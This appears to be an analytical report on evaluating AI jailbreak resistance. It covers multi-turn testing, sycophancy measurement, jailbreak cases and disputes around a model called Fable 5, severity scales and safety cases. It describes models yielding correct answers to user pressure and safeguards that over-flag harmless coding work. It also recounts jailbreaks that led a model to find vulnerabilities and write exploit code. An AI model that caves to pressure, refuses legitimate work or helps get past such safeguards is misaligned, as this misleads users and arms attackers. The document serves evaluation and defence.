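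That rule is right for prohibited help, but the judge's false alarms add up over turns as they do over repeated tries. At the false-positive rate of FAR.AI's judge, about 37% of harmless 20-turn conversations would be wrongly marked as failures. Two developers who follow Anthropic's rule will also get different failure rates if one stops at five turns and the other at 20. Since a simulated user can take the same scenario in different directions, testers need several runs of each scenario and an uncertainty interval that treats each scenario, rather than each run, as the unit.

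Anthropic also wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would pass a test that counts refusals, yet Ryan quotes the company as calling a refusal to engage with a user in crisis "itself, a failure". A model trained to become suspicious after ten turns would likewise do very well under simulated pressure, but it would fail a student who has spent an hour asking honest questions about toxicology. A multi-turn test needs some long, harmless conversations to catch this.

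### When a change of mind is justified

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user *sycophancy*. They usually measure it with a flip rate, the share of answers that the model changes after the user disagrees. A high flip rate can be good or bad, depending on whether the user or the model was right.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes *unsupported yielding* from *rational updating*. Unsupported yielding is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons when the user pushes back without new information. Rational updating is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when the user supplies relevant evidence. A developer should report both, because training a model to resist all disagreement can reduce unsupported yielding at the expense of rational updating.

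Even without pressure, models change some answers when someone asks them again. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) controls for this across eleven frontier models and about 760,000 replays. In each replay, the model sees a question, an answer already given (usually its own), one line of pushback and a request to answer again. A matched control deletes only the pushback. The effect of the pushback is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it. The control matters a great deal for some models. Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate without pushback reached 26% on one group of arithmetic questions, and without the control, researchers would have attributed all of those flips to the user's pressure.

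On 240 short moral dilemmas, the models' ranking depended on how the user disagreed. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control. When the user mildly questioned the verdict without offering another, the difference was 4.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with 13.1 points for the stated opinion and 21.7 for the mild challenge. Across ten of the models, the average correlation between rankings under the two kinds of disagreement was −0.01. A claim that one model is "less sycophantic" than another may therefore be true only for the wording the testers used.

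Effects also depended on the questions. They were nearly 40 points larger on dilemmas where the model's answers were already split than on those where it always gave the same verdict, so a tester can make a model look firm by choosing questions it answers consistently.

Huang and Zhang don't treat any verdict on the moral dilemmas as the truth, so none of the flips counts as an error. They used arithmetic for questions with a correct answer. Under pressure, one model worked the problem out again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any working. Both would count as giving way in an ordinary flip rate.

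The content of the disagreement also matters. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the question "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while a false claim from the user changed 15–34%. Between 13% and 27.5% of trials ended with the model reversing a correct judgement. The neutral question is a useful baseline because only the increase above that rate can be due to the false claim.

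Huang and Zhang used one line of pushback per replay, so their results don't show what happens when a user keeps disagreeing. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) provides some evidence on repetition. A wrong answer that appeared once in the text, with nobody arguing for it, moved the model in 91.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% when one named speaker gave it. When the answer appeared six times without a speaker, the rate fell to 74.7%. When six different speakers gave it, the rate was 62.7%, higher than with one speaker. Much of what looks like yielding to a persistent person may therefore be a reaction to the wrong answer appearing in the text. A study of repeated disagreement needs a control in which the wrong answer appears just as often but nobody argues for it.

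Asking the model how confident it is won't reveal the problem. In the same experiments, models that switched from a correct answer to a wrong one gave the wrong answer an average probability of 92%.

### Measuring drift

Evidence on drift is thinner. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* names longer interactions among the areas where the company is still expanding its tests.

A simple design would separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of pressure. Suppose a school's tutoring bot is instructed never to give final answers to homework. A tester asks for one at turn 2 in 200 conversations, and the bot gives it in 10 of them (5%). In another 200, the tester chats about unrelated schoolwork first and asks at turn 40, and the bot gives the answer in 30 (15%). Length has added 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 16. If the tester spends those 40 turns pleading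 instead and the rate is 25%, the pleading has added another 10 points. A developer who ran only the pleading version would attribute the whole rise to persuasion and might train the model to resist arguments, when half of the rise came from the bot losing track of an early instruction.

### The share unbroken after each turn

A single failure rate for long conversations does not show when the failures happened. The EPFL team measures how quickly attacks succeed as well as whether they do. A developer can show this by plotting the share of conversations in which no attack has succeeded after each turn. The first point on the curve is the single-prompt result, measured with the same goals and the same judge, so readers can see what the later turns added.

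The difficulty is that some conversations end early. The software may crash, the simulated user may give up, or the conversation may exceed the model's length limit. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a trial, and they use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each conversation for as long as it lasted. If nₜ conversations are still running at turn t and dₜ of them break at that turn, then

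share unbroken after turn t = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ).

Here is an invented test of 20 conversations with a limit of four turns.

| Turn | Still running | Broken at this turn | Ended early after this turn, unbroken | Estimated share unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 54% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 43% |

Nine conversations broke, seven ended early and four reached the limit unbroken. The estimated chance that a conversation stays unbroken through four turns is 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 43%.

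A tester who drops the seven unfinished conversations has 13 left, of which four are unbroken, and reports 31%. This is an alarmist error because the model resisted at every turn of the dropped conversations. Counting all seven as unbroken gives 11 out of 20, or 55%, which is a complacent error because some of them would probably have broken later.

The 95% interval is wide. Greenwood's formula, the standard one for this estimate, gives a standard error of

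share unbroken × √(sum of dₜ / (nₜ(nₜ − dₜ)) over the turns),

which is about 14 points here, for an interval of 16% to 70%. The last step alone depends on five conversations, so a developer should print the number still running beside each point on the curve.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is also biased if the reason a conversation ends is related to its risk of breaking. If the simulated user gives up mainly when the model is firm, the unfinished conversations were safer than average and 43% is too low. If the attacker stops after getting the help and the judge has missed it, 43% is too high. When the reasons are unknown, the tester can publish the lowest and highest possible results. If all seven unfinished conversations had gone on to break, 20% of the 20 would be unbroken, and if none had, 55% would be. A conversation that the system's own monitor shuts down should count as unbroken up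 to the limit, because the safeguard has worked.

The curve may also show whether persuasion builds up. If earlier messages had no effect on later ones, the chance of breaking at each turn would stay level or fall, because the conversations that break easily would drop out first. A chance that rises from turn to turn suggests that earlier messages make later ones more effective. In the example, it rises from 10% at the first turn to between 20% and 25% afterwards, but 20 conversations are far too few to be sure that the rise is real.

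An attacker can also abandon one conversation and start another. In the competition Zou described, few individual chats succeeded, but the participants together broke every agent. If each conversation had a 43% chance of staying unbroken for four turns and conversations were independent, the chance that two in a row did so would be 0.43², or about 19%. A curve for one conversation therefore overstates the protection against someone who can start again, unless the developer bans the account.

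For the invented test, the developer could write:

"On 1 December 2026 we ran 20 conversations of up to four turns with our system, with its filters on. Another model played a user who sought help with fraud and adapted to each reply. We estimate that 43% of such conversations would remain unbroken after four turns (95% interval 16% to 70%, not accounting for our judge's errors). Seven conversations ended early, so the share of these 20 that would have remained unbroken is between 20% and 55%, depending on how those seven would have continued. We did not test longer conversations, human persuaders or users who start again after a refusal."

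## What release reveals about earlier claims

Once a company releases a model, far more people attack it than the company could hire as testers. Their attacks test the company's earlier claims, but the results are hard to interpret because nobody counts the attackers, some of them have reasons to keep a success quiet, and the company usually decides whether a reported break is real. The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a well-documented example, because a dispute over one jailbreak took the model offline for 19 days and led Anthropic to publish much of its side of the argument.

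### The claims at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that without the safeguards, the model wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials on flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. In Fable 5, classifiers screen for dangerous cybersecurity work and pass the requests they flag to Opus 4.8.

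At launch, Anthropic said that a bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing" and that outside red teams had also failed to find one, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. VKTR adds that Anthropic acknowledged that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. Three days after launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* put the total testing time at "thousands of hours", counting work by the US government, the UK's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff, and said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

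The evidence for the bounty claim is weaker than the claim implies. The public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took "on the order of 1,000 hours", so "over 1,000" was more definite than the underlying estimate. The bounty also tested Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. Only a smaller private competition targeted Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions was a successful jailbreak. Participants had no API access for highly automated attacks and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists these limits in the system card, but the sentence ITPro quoted includes none of them.

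AISI had also made more progress than Quartz (2026) suggested when it reported that thousands of hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they had extended it so that the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They couldn't yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably, and they were still testing on release day.

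The claim of "no universal jailbreak" was still accurate by Anthropic's definition, which requires a method that unlocks most or all cyber tasks, whereas FAR.AI counts harmful written replies. The system card doesn't give the share of questions that AISI's jailbreak unlocked, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have reached FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters. AISI warned that its testing window was short and its methods were new to long tasks, so the times it reported shouldn't be used to compare Fable 5 with other models.

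Other results in the card support the claim that Fable 5 was much harder to misuse than its predecessors. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards. The security firm Trajectory Labs got the Opus 4.8 stand-in to exploit a Firefox flaw, but needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version of the safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it expected the safeguards to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", a forecast that is more useful to readers than the total hours, but much less reassuring.

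### The first public jailbreak claim

Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had "liberated" the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he posted screenshots and claimed to have obtained useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It added that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

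Screenshots don't show how often a method works or whether the answers are correct. Anthropic's rebuttal is hard to check too, because SecurityWeek's account doesn't include the comparison with public sources or describe how the usage review worked. The point about the wrong model is plausible, since Fable 5 reroutes flagged requests to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes several professional evaluation organisations that had the same trouble and couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or rerouted them.

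Part of the disagreement was about the word "jailbreak". Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Most researchers would also count coaxing a model past its own refusals as a jailbreak, though a minor one. A company that builds severity into the definition can deny that a jailbreak happened when it actually means that the jailbreak did little harm.

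### The Amazon report and the directive

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

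Officials said very little about their evidence. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the fullest account of their side. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had also broken the model, and that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence and the letter contained no specific details. These accounts differ on how many groups broke the model. Amazon's report and the government's technical assessment could settle the matter, but they don't appear to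 be public.

Anthropic then tested weaker models on the findings in Amazon's report. It says that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that what Amazon *obtained* gave attackers little they didn't already have.

Anthropic's tests of weaker models are weaker evidence about what Amazon's technique *could* obtain. The researchers had applied the technique to particular code, and the same prompts might have uncovered harder flaws elsewhere. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but the tests it describes cover only the findings in the report. A flaw is also easier to find when the tester already knows it is there, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts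 the weaker models needed or how many false alarms they raised.

### Whether the suspension was justified

On 12 June, officials were dealing with a three-day-old model whose underlying ability to write exploits far exceeded that of Opus 4.8. AISI had partly broken its safeguards within days, and a credible company was reporting another break. The comparison with weaker models that later did most to calm the dispute was still incomplete. If officials saw a 2% chance that the technique unlocked the model's full abilities, a suspension was justified as long as the resulting harm would have been more than 50 times the harm of suspending. Officials could also lift a suspension later, but they couldn't take back a working exploit that an attacker already had.

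Anthropic objected that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one of them would, as a general rule, "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The suspension was also very disruptive, since Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A ban on foreign nationals was an odd remedy, because the jailbreak would have worked just as well for an American.

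Anthropic is right about the general rule, but a pause of a few days while government testers reproduced the attack was still a defensible precaution. The published evidence provides much less support for a suspension of nearly three weeks, although Anthropic used some of that time to build a new classifier. CNAS proposes a standing process in which officials would reproduce a reported attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models and grade its severity before choosing a response. That would have tested the main point in dispute, which was how far the technique could go.

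The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. The safeguards had changed in the meantime, so lifting the controls doesn't show that the government had come to see the original jailbreak as harmless. The new classifier isn't evidence that Anthropic had come to see it as dangerous, either.

### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop that technique before this test, so the result is evidence that the repair worked. It is not evidence that Fable 5 resists new attacks, though a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the model now blocks 99% of jailbreaks.

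The figure is incomplete even as a claim about one technique. Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it tried or whether they included reworded versions. If one attempt in 200 had got through, the observed block rate would be 99.5%, but the 95% Wilson interval would run from 97.2% to 99.9%. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, the rate of useful successes is lower still, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

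Anthropic acknowledges, without giving a number, that the new classifier used in the repair flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Users had already complained that the original safeguards were too broad. Readers could hardly have predicted those complaints from the system card, which reports a 0.01% refusal rate for benign requests through the API. That rate covers sensitive topics in general rather than everyday programming, and it presumably doesn't count a harmless request as refused if the classifiers pass it to Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 answers it.

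Anthropic also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". This outside opinion is valuable, but without the center's methods or results, readers can't tell which attacks it tried.

### Since the model's return

No confirmed universal jailbreak of Fable 5 appears to have become public since its return. FAR.AI's search in July found none. In a 3 August article about jailbreak reporting, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper named GPT-5.6 Sol as the most recent advanced model with a universal jailbreak. For Fable 5, they mentioned only the alleged narrow one. The hundreds of harmful replies that Franco collected came from attacks each written for a single request. AISI was still working on its jailbreak at launch, and its final result for Fable 5 doesn't appear to be public.

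This record covers several systems. Anthropic changed the cyber classifier before the model returned, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes further work on the biology classifier to give researchers more access. By December, iAfrica was reporting test results for Fable 5.2. Each version has been public for less than the six months since June.

Readers also can't use the record to test Anthropic's forecast that someone will "eventually" find a universal jailbreak, because the forecast has no date. If the company had given, for example, a 40% chance that someone would find one within six months, readers could compare that number with what happened and, over several releases, learn how accurate its forecasts are.

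### Two severity scales

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to express how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it had been developing with partners including Amazon. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the scale was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own scale in November. According to Ferreira, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on the scale before then.

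Both scales cover cybersecurity and rate a jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to obtain. In Anthropic's draft, reviewers add the four scores and convert the total to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, it is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposes a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if no fix is possible soon.

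The Forum scores each axis from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Severity and likelihood add up to a final rating from low to critical, and capability gain sets the minimum and maximum for that rating. A jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, and the developer should handle it through its normal policies.

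If Anthropic's tests on weaker models were right, its own scale would put Amazon's finding at CJS-0. Someone who believed the technique could reach harder flaws would give it a capability gain above zero and then score the other three axes. A scale like this shows where two sides disagree, but they need evidence to resolve it.

Both scales measure capability gain against the tools attackers have at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same result today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This approach is sensible for judging one jailbreak, but if another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the score for a jailbreak of Fable 5 falls, even though Fable 5 is no safer and the world is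 more dangerous. We therefore can't use severity scores from different years to tell whether safeguards have improved.

### Scoring a hypothetical jailbreak

Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find and exploit flaws in one kind of web application. It works on most programs of that kind and saves a specialist several days of work. An experienced user has to steer it, and people share it in a private chat group. Two reviewers might score it on the Forum's scale like this, with the meanings of 0 and 3 taken from Ferreira:

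| Axis | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools | Similar to the model without safeguards | 2 | 1 |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber work | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person must steer it | A novice can run it with little effort | 1 | 2 |
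| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | | 6 | 5 |

Reviewer A thinks several saved days are a large gain, while reviewer B notes that commercial scanners already find many of the same flaws. B thinks a keen amateur could learn to steer the jailbreak in an afternoon. A expects the chat group to leak it, while B scores the jailbreak on how secret it is now. All these judgements are reasonable. The totals differ by only one point even though the reviewers disagree on three of the four axes, so a published rating should include the separate scores.

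The same jailbreak could score higher under Anthropic's draft than on the Forum's scale. Under the draft, a jailbreak gets the top capability score, 4, if it significantly accelerates experts and would have severe consequences if misused. Reviewer A might give this jailbreak a 3 or 4 under the draft, but a 3 on the Forum's scale requires something close to the model's full ability.

### Whether adding the scores makes sense

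The axis scores are ordinal, so they rank jailbreaks on each axis, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 0 to 1. A ranking based on total scores therefore depends on which numbers the scale uses. For example, a jailbreak that scores 3, 0, 1 and 0 has a total of 4, and one that scores 1, 1, 2 and 1 has a total of 5, so the second looks worse. If the scale used 0, 1, 3 and 9 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, every axis would keep the same order, but the totals would be 10 and 6, and the first jailbreak would look worse.

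Adding the scores has a reasonable defence. Expected harm is roughly the damage each attack can do, multiplied by the number of targets and the number of people able to use the jailbreak. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying, so the sum works if each point stands for the same multiple of risk, say fivefold. Anthropic does call its levels "logarithmic in spirit". But a step in discoverability would then have to raise the risk by the same factor as a step in capability gain, and neither organisation appears to have published data to support that. Expected harm is also zero whenever the capability gain is zero. A sum can't represent this, so both scales need, and have, a special rule for that case.

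0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* multiplies each component of its score by a fixed weight and adds the results. In its worked example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 out of 10 for affecting 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, transferring to 2 of 3 subjects and having an average fidelity of 80%. Adding proportions is easier to justify than adding ordinal scores, but the weights are still a judgement, and no component measures what an attacker gains over existing tools. CNAS proposes an axis called depth, which separates single answers from multi-turn conversations and long agentic tasks. Neither of the two industry scales has a separate axis for depth, though one would have distinguished what AISI had achieved at launch from a universal jailbreak for long tasks.

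Neither Anthropic nor the Forum appears to have published a test of whether different reviewers give the same scores. If two reviewers agreed on each axis 80% of the time, independently of the other axes, they would agree on all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A simple trial would be to give 50 past reports to reviewers from the developer, a rival, the government and a university, then publish how often they agree on each axis and on the final band. Until someone does this, a rating is good enough for deciding which report to handle first, but too uncertain for deciding whether a government should take a model offline.

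### What a developer can learn from use

Deployment data can show which techniques people try, which ones work under real conditions, and how long repairs take. It has an important advantage over testing because real attackers bring methods and goals that no tester thought of. Anthropic, for example, keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, which lets its staff look for misuse that the classifiers missed.

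A count of blocked requests is easy to misread because a block may come late. In one exploit-writing benchmark, Anthropic found that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. A developer should report what the model provided before a run was flagged.

The number of confirmed breaks excludes any that nobody noticed. Suppose a review catches each break independently with probability d, and finds none. If there were B breaks, the chance of missing them all would be (1 − d)ᴮ. The 95% upper bound on B is the largest number for which this chance is at least 5%.

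| Chance that the review catches a break | Breaks that could have happened although it found none |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

A technique that goes undetected by the monitor once will probably go undetected every time, so the misses in real reviews aren't independent. Anthropic's finding of "no evidence" of successful circumvention is therefore hard to interpret without a detection rate. The company could estimate one by having staff run known jailbreaks from ordinary-looking accounts and counting how many the reviewers catch, but the estimate wouldn't cover techniques the staff don't know.

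Outside reports provide another estimate of how many techniques succeed. Suppose monitoring finds 20 successful techniques, outside researchers report 10, and 4 appear on both lists. Monitoring found 4 of the 10 that researchers reported, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all successful techniques, there are about 20/0.4 = 50 in total, of which 24 are on neither list. This method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, tends to give too low a number here because both lists are likely to include the conspicuous jailbreaks and miss the well-hidden ones.

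The number of attackers is also unknown. If confirmed breaks fall from 20 a month to 5, the safeguards may have improved, or attackers may have moved to a model that is cheaper to break. FAR.AI's price of $58 for a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 makes the second explanation quite plausible.

Time to fix should be measured from when the developer receives a usable report until someone outside the company confirms that the repair also works on variants of the attack. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the directive, but it hasn't said when it first learned of Amazon's technique or when the classifier was ready.

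### How jailbreaks become public

The rules for reporting jailbreaks affect how much anyone can prove from the public record. Gleave and Barton-Cooper found in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, both companies run bounties that require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has fixed, unless the company consents to publication. A researcher who refuses to sign has no safe way to tell the company, and may post the finding on social media instead.

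After the suspension, Anthropic opened a different channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, report the same method to other affected companies, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The lack of a public universal jailbreak is therefore better evidence about Fable 5's cyber safeguards than about its biology safeguards, because someone who succeeded in the biology bounty might not be free to say so. The evidence about the cyber safeguards is still limited because the channel doesn't pay for submissions.

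At other companies, a report can get lost. Barton-Cooper says that he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. He and Gleave write that Google relies on feedback buttons and forms inside its products, which leave no room to describe a method. They also argue that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from recording a risk, because the record could later help prove negligence. A company may therefore have no confirmed jailbreaks because nobody is reading the reports.

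These channels distort the public record in both directions. Minor jailbreaks with dramatic screenshots spread quickly on social media, which encourages alarmist errors, while serious ones are more likely to be kept private by a non-disclosure agreement or a government office, which encourages complacent errors. Because developers also grade the severity of reports about their own products, outsiders can't easily correct for either distortion.

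Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them on a common scale and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, researchers could publish, and the clearinghouse would report how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from six US universities released in July 2026, is an early version of part of this. It sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988, but it depends on developers choosing to respond.

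## Expert judgement, its biases and their remedies

Different kinds of tests often give conflicting results. A developer deciding whether to release a system may find that no attacks in a static benchmark succeeded, an automated attacker sometimes got through, and a red team broke the system in a week. No standard formula combines these results, because they concern different attackers with different budgets, so people have to judge how much each one matters. They can set out that judgement for others to check in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

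### From red-team effort to expected harm

AISI and its collaborators have published a detailed example for jailbreaks, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). It describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer sets a limit on the harm the assistant may add in an average year, and tries to show that the safeguards keep the added harm below that limit.

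The developer starts by measuring red-team effort. Threat experts write a set of harmful requests that covers what an attacker would need to ask. Testers try to get these answered in any order, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the system without safeguards). This gives a curve for each tester of how many requests had been fulfilled after a given time. Account bans would keep interrupting the work, so the developer doesn't enforce them. Instead, it tells testers when they would have been banned and adds the time that a separate team needed to get round a ban. Testers earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company.

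The developer then converts the testers' effort into attackers' effort and combines the curves into an estimate of E(r), the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Suppose a novice using the unprotected assistant would make Q requests a day. With the safeguards on, the novice needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success as r/Q days without them. In this model, safeguards slow attackers down and some attackers give up before they succeed, but an attack never becomes impossible.

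The last step is expected harm. If attackers make *a* attempts a year and each success does damage D, then

expected harm per year = a × D × average chance of success,

where the average is over the different lengths of time that attackers are willing to spend. The harm added by the assistant is this figure minus the same figure for a world without the assistant. (The published equation for that world uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This must be a misprint, because the added harm could then never be above zero.)

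In an invented example, attackers make 20 attempts a year and each success causes $100 million of damage. The safeguards add two months of jailbreaking to every month of work. Nine in ten attackers quit after three months, and the rest quit after nine months.

| | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success within three months | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
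| Chance of success within nine months | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Average over all attackers | 0.65% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Expected harm per year | $13 million | $92 million | $26 million |

The safeguards reduce the added harm from $79 million a year to $13 million. But the red team measured only the delay, and experts estimated almost all the other inputs. If another expert expects 100 attempts a year instead of 20, the estimate of added harm with safeguards rises to $65 million. If the limit on added harm is $20 million, the two experts would reach opposite decisions from the same red-team results.

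Clymer and colleagues describe their model as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and deal with the uncertainty mainly by choosing cautious values. The caution compounds when the factors are multiplied. An expert who doubles each of six factors to be safe ends up with 64 times the best estimate. The result may still be a valid upper bound, but anyone who reads it as a forecast will overestimate the risk. Clymer and colleagues also warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf".

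They also simulate the release of a universal jailbreak after launch. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the limit because novices need time to use the answers, so a developer that responds within one month is fast enough. They acknowledge that this reasoning doesn't apply to harms an attacker could cause in a few days. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that red teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but calls for more research on how that difficulty relates to overall risk.

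### Adding up the doubts

The conclusion of the example safety case depends on ten lowest-level claims, not counting one that follows from the definition of the limit. These include claims that the test requests resemble what attackers would ask, that the testers are more skilled than novices, that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that the developer will act within a month of a warning. Expert assessment provides at least part of the evidence for six of the ten.

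Suppose a simpler case has four premises, all of them necessary, and experts give each a 95% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is false is at most 4 × 5% = 20%, so the chance that all four are true is at least 80%. If the premises are independent, it is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If they could only be false together, because of a single underlying problem, it is 95%. With ten premises at 95% each, the guaranteed minimum falls to 50%, and the chance is about 60% if they are independent. To guarantee a 95% chance that all ten are true, the experts would need to be 99.5% sure of each.

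*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied both calculations to part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the argument that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. The argument has seven components, and each would need a probability of about 99.3% for the whole to reach 95%. With illustrative figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims, and further doubts about the assumptions linking them, multiplication gave 20% and the sum of doubts gave a bound below zero. Only multiplication assumes that the premises are independent, although Barrett and colleagues treat both methods as doing so. The sum of doubts gives a valid lower bound however the premises are related.

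A confidence figure for a safety case measures confidence in the argument that the system is safe. If a premise is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the system may still be safe. For example, the testers may be less skilled than the developer claimed, but attackers may still fail to find a jailbreak. So "We are 60% confident in our safety case" doesn't mean there is a 40% chance of disaster.

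Two lines of evidence justify more confidence than one when either would be enough alone. If an automated search and an expert red team each justify 80% confidence and are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. But the two often share a weakness. If both rely on the same judge, and there is a 10% chance that the judge is too unreliable for either result to count, that chance falls to 0.9 × 96%, or about 86%.

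A test also adds little if its result was likely whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a robust system would pass a static benchmark 99% of the time and a weak one 80% of the time. Someone who was 50% sure the system was robust should be only 55% sure after it passes. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend looking at how much the evidence changed the experts' confidence, since experts who are 90% sure after a test may have been 89% sure before it.

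### Objections to a single figure

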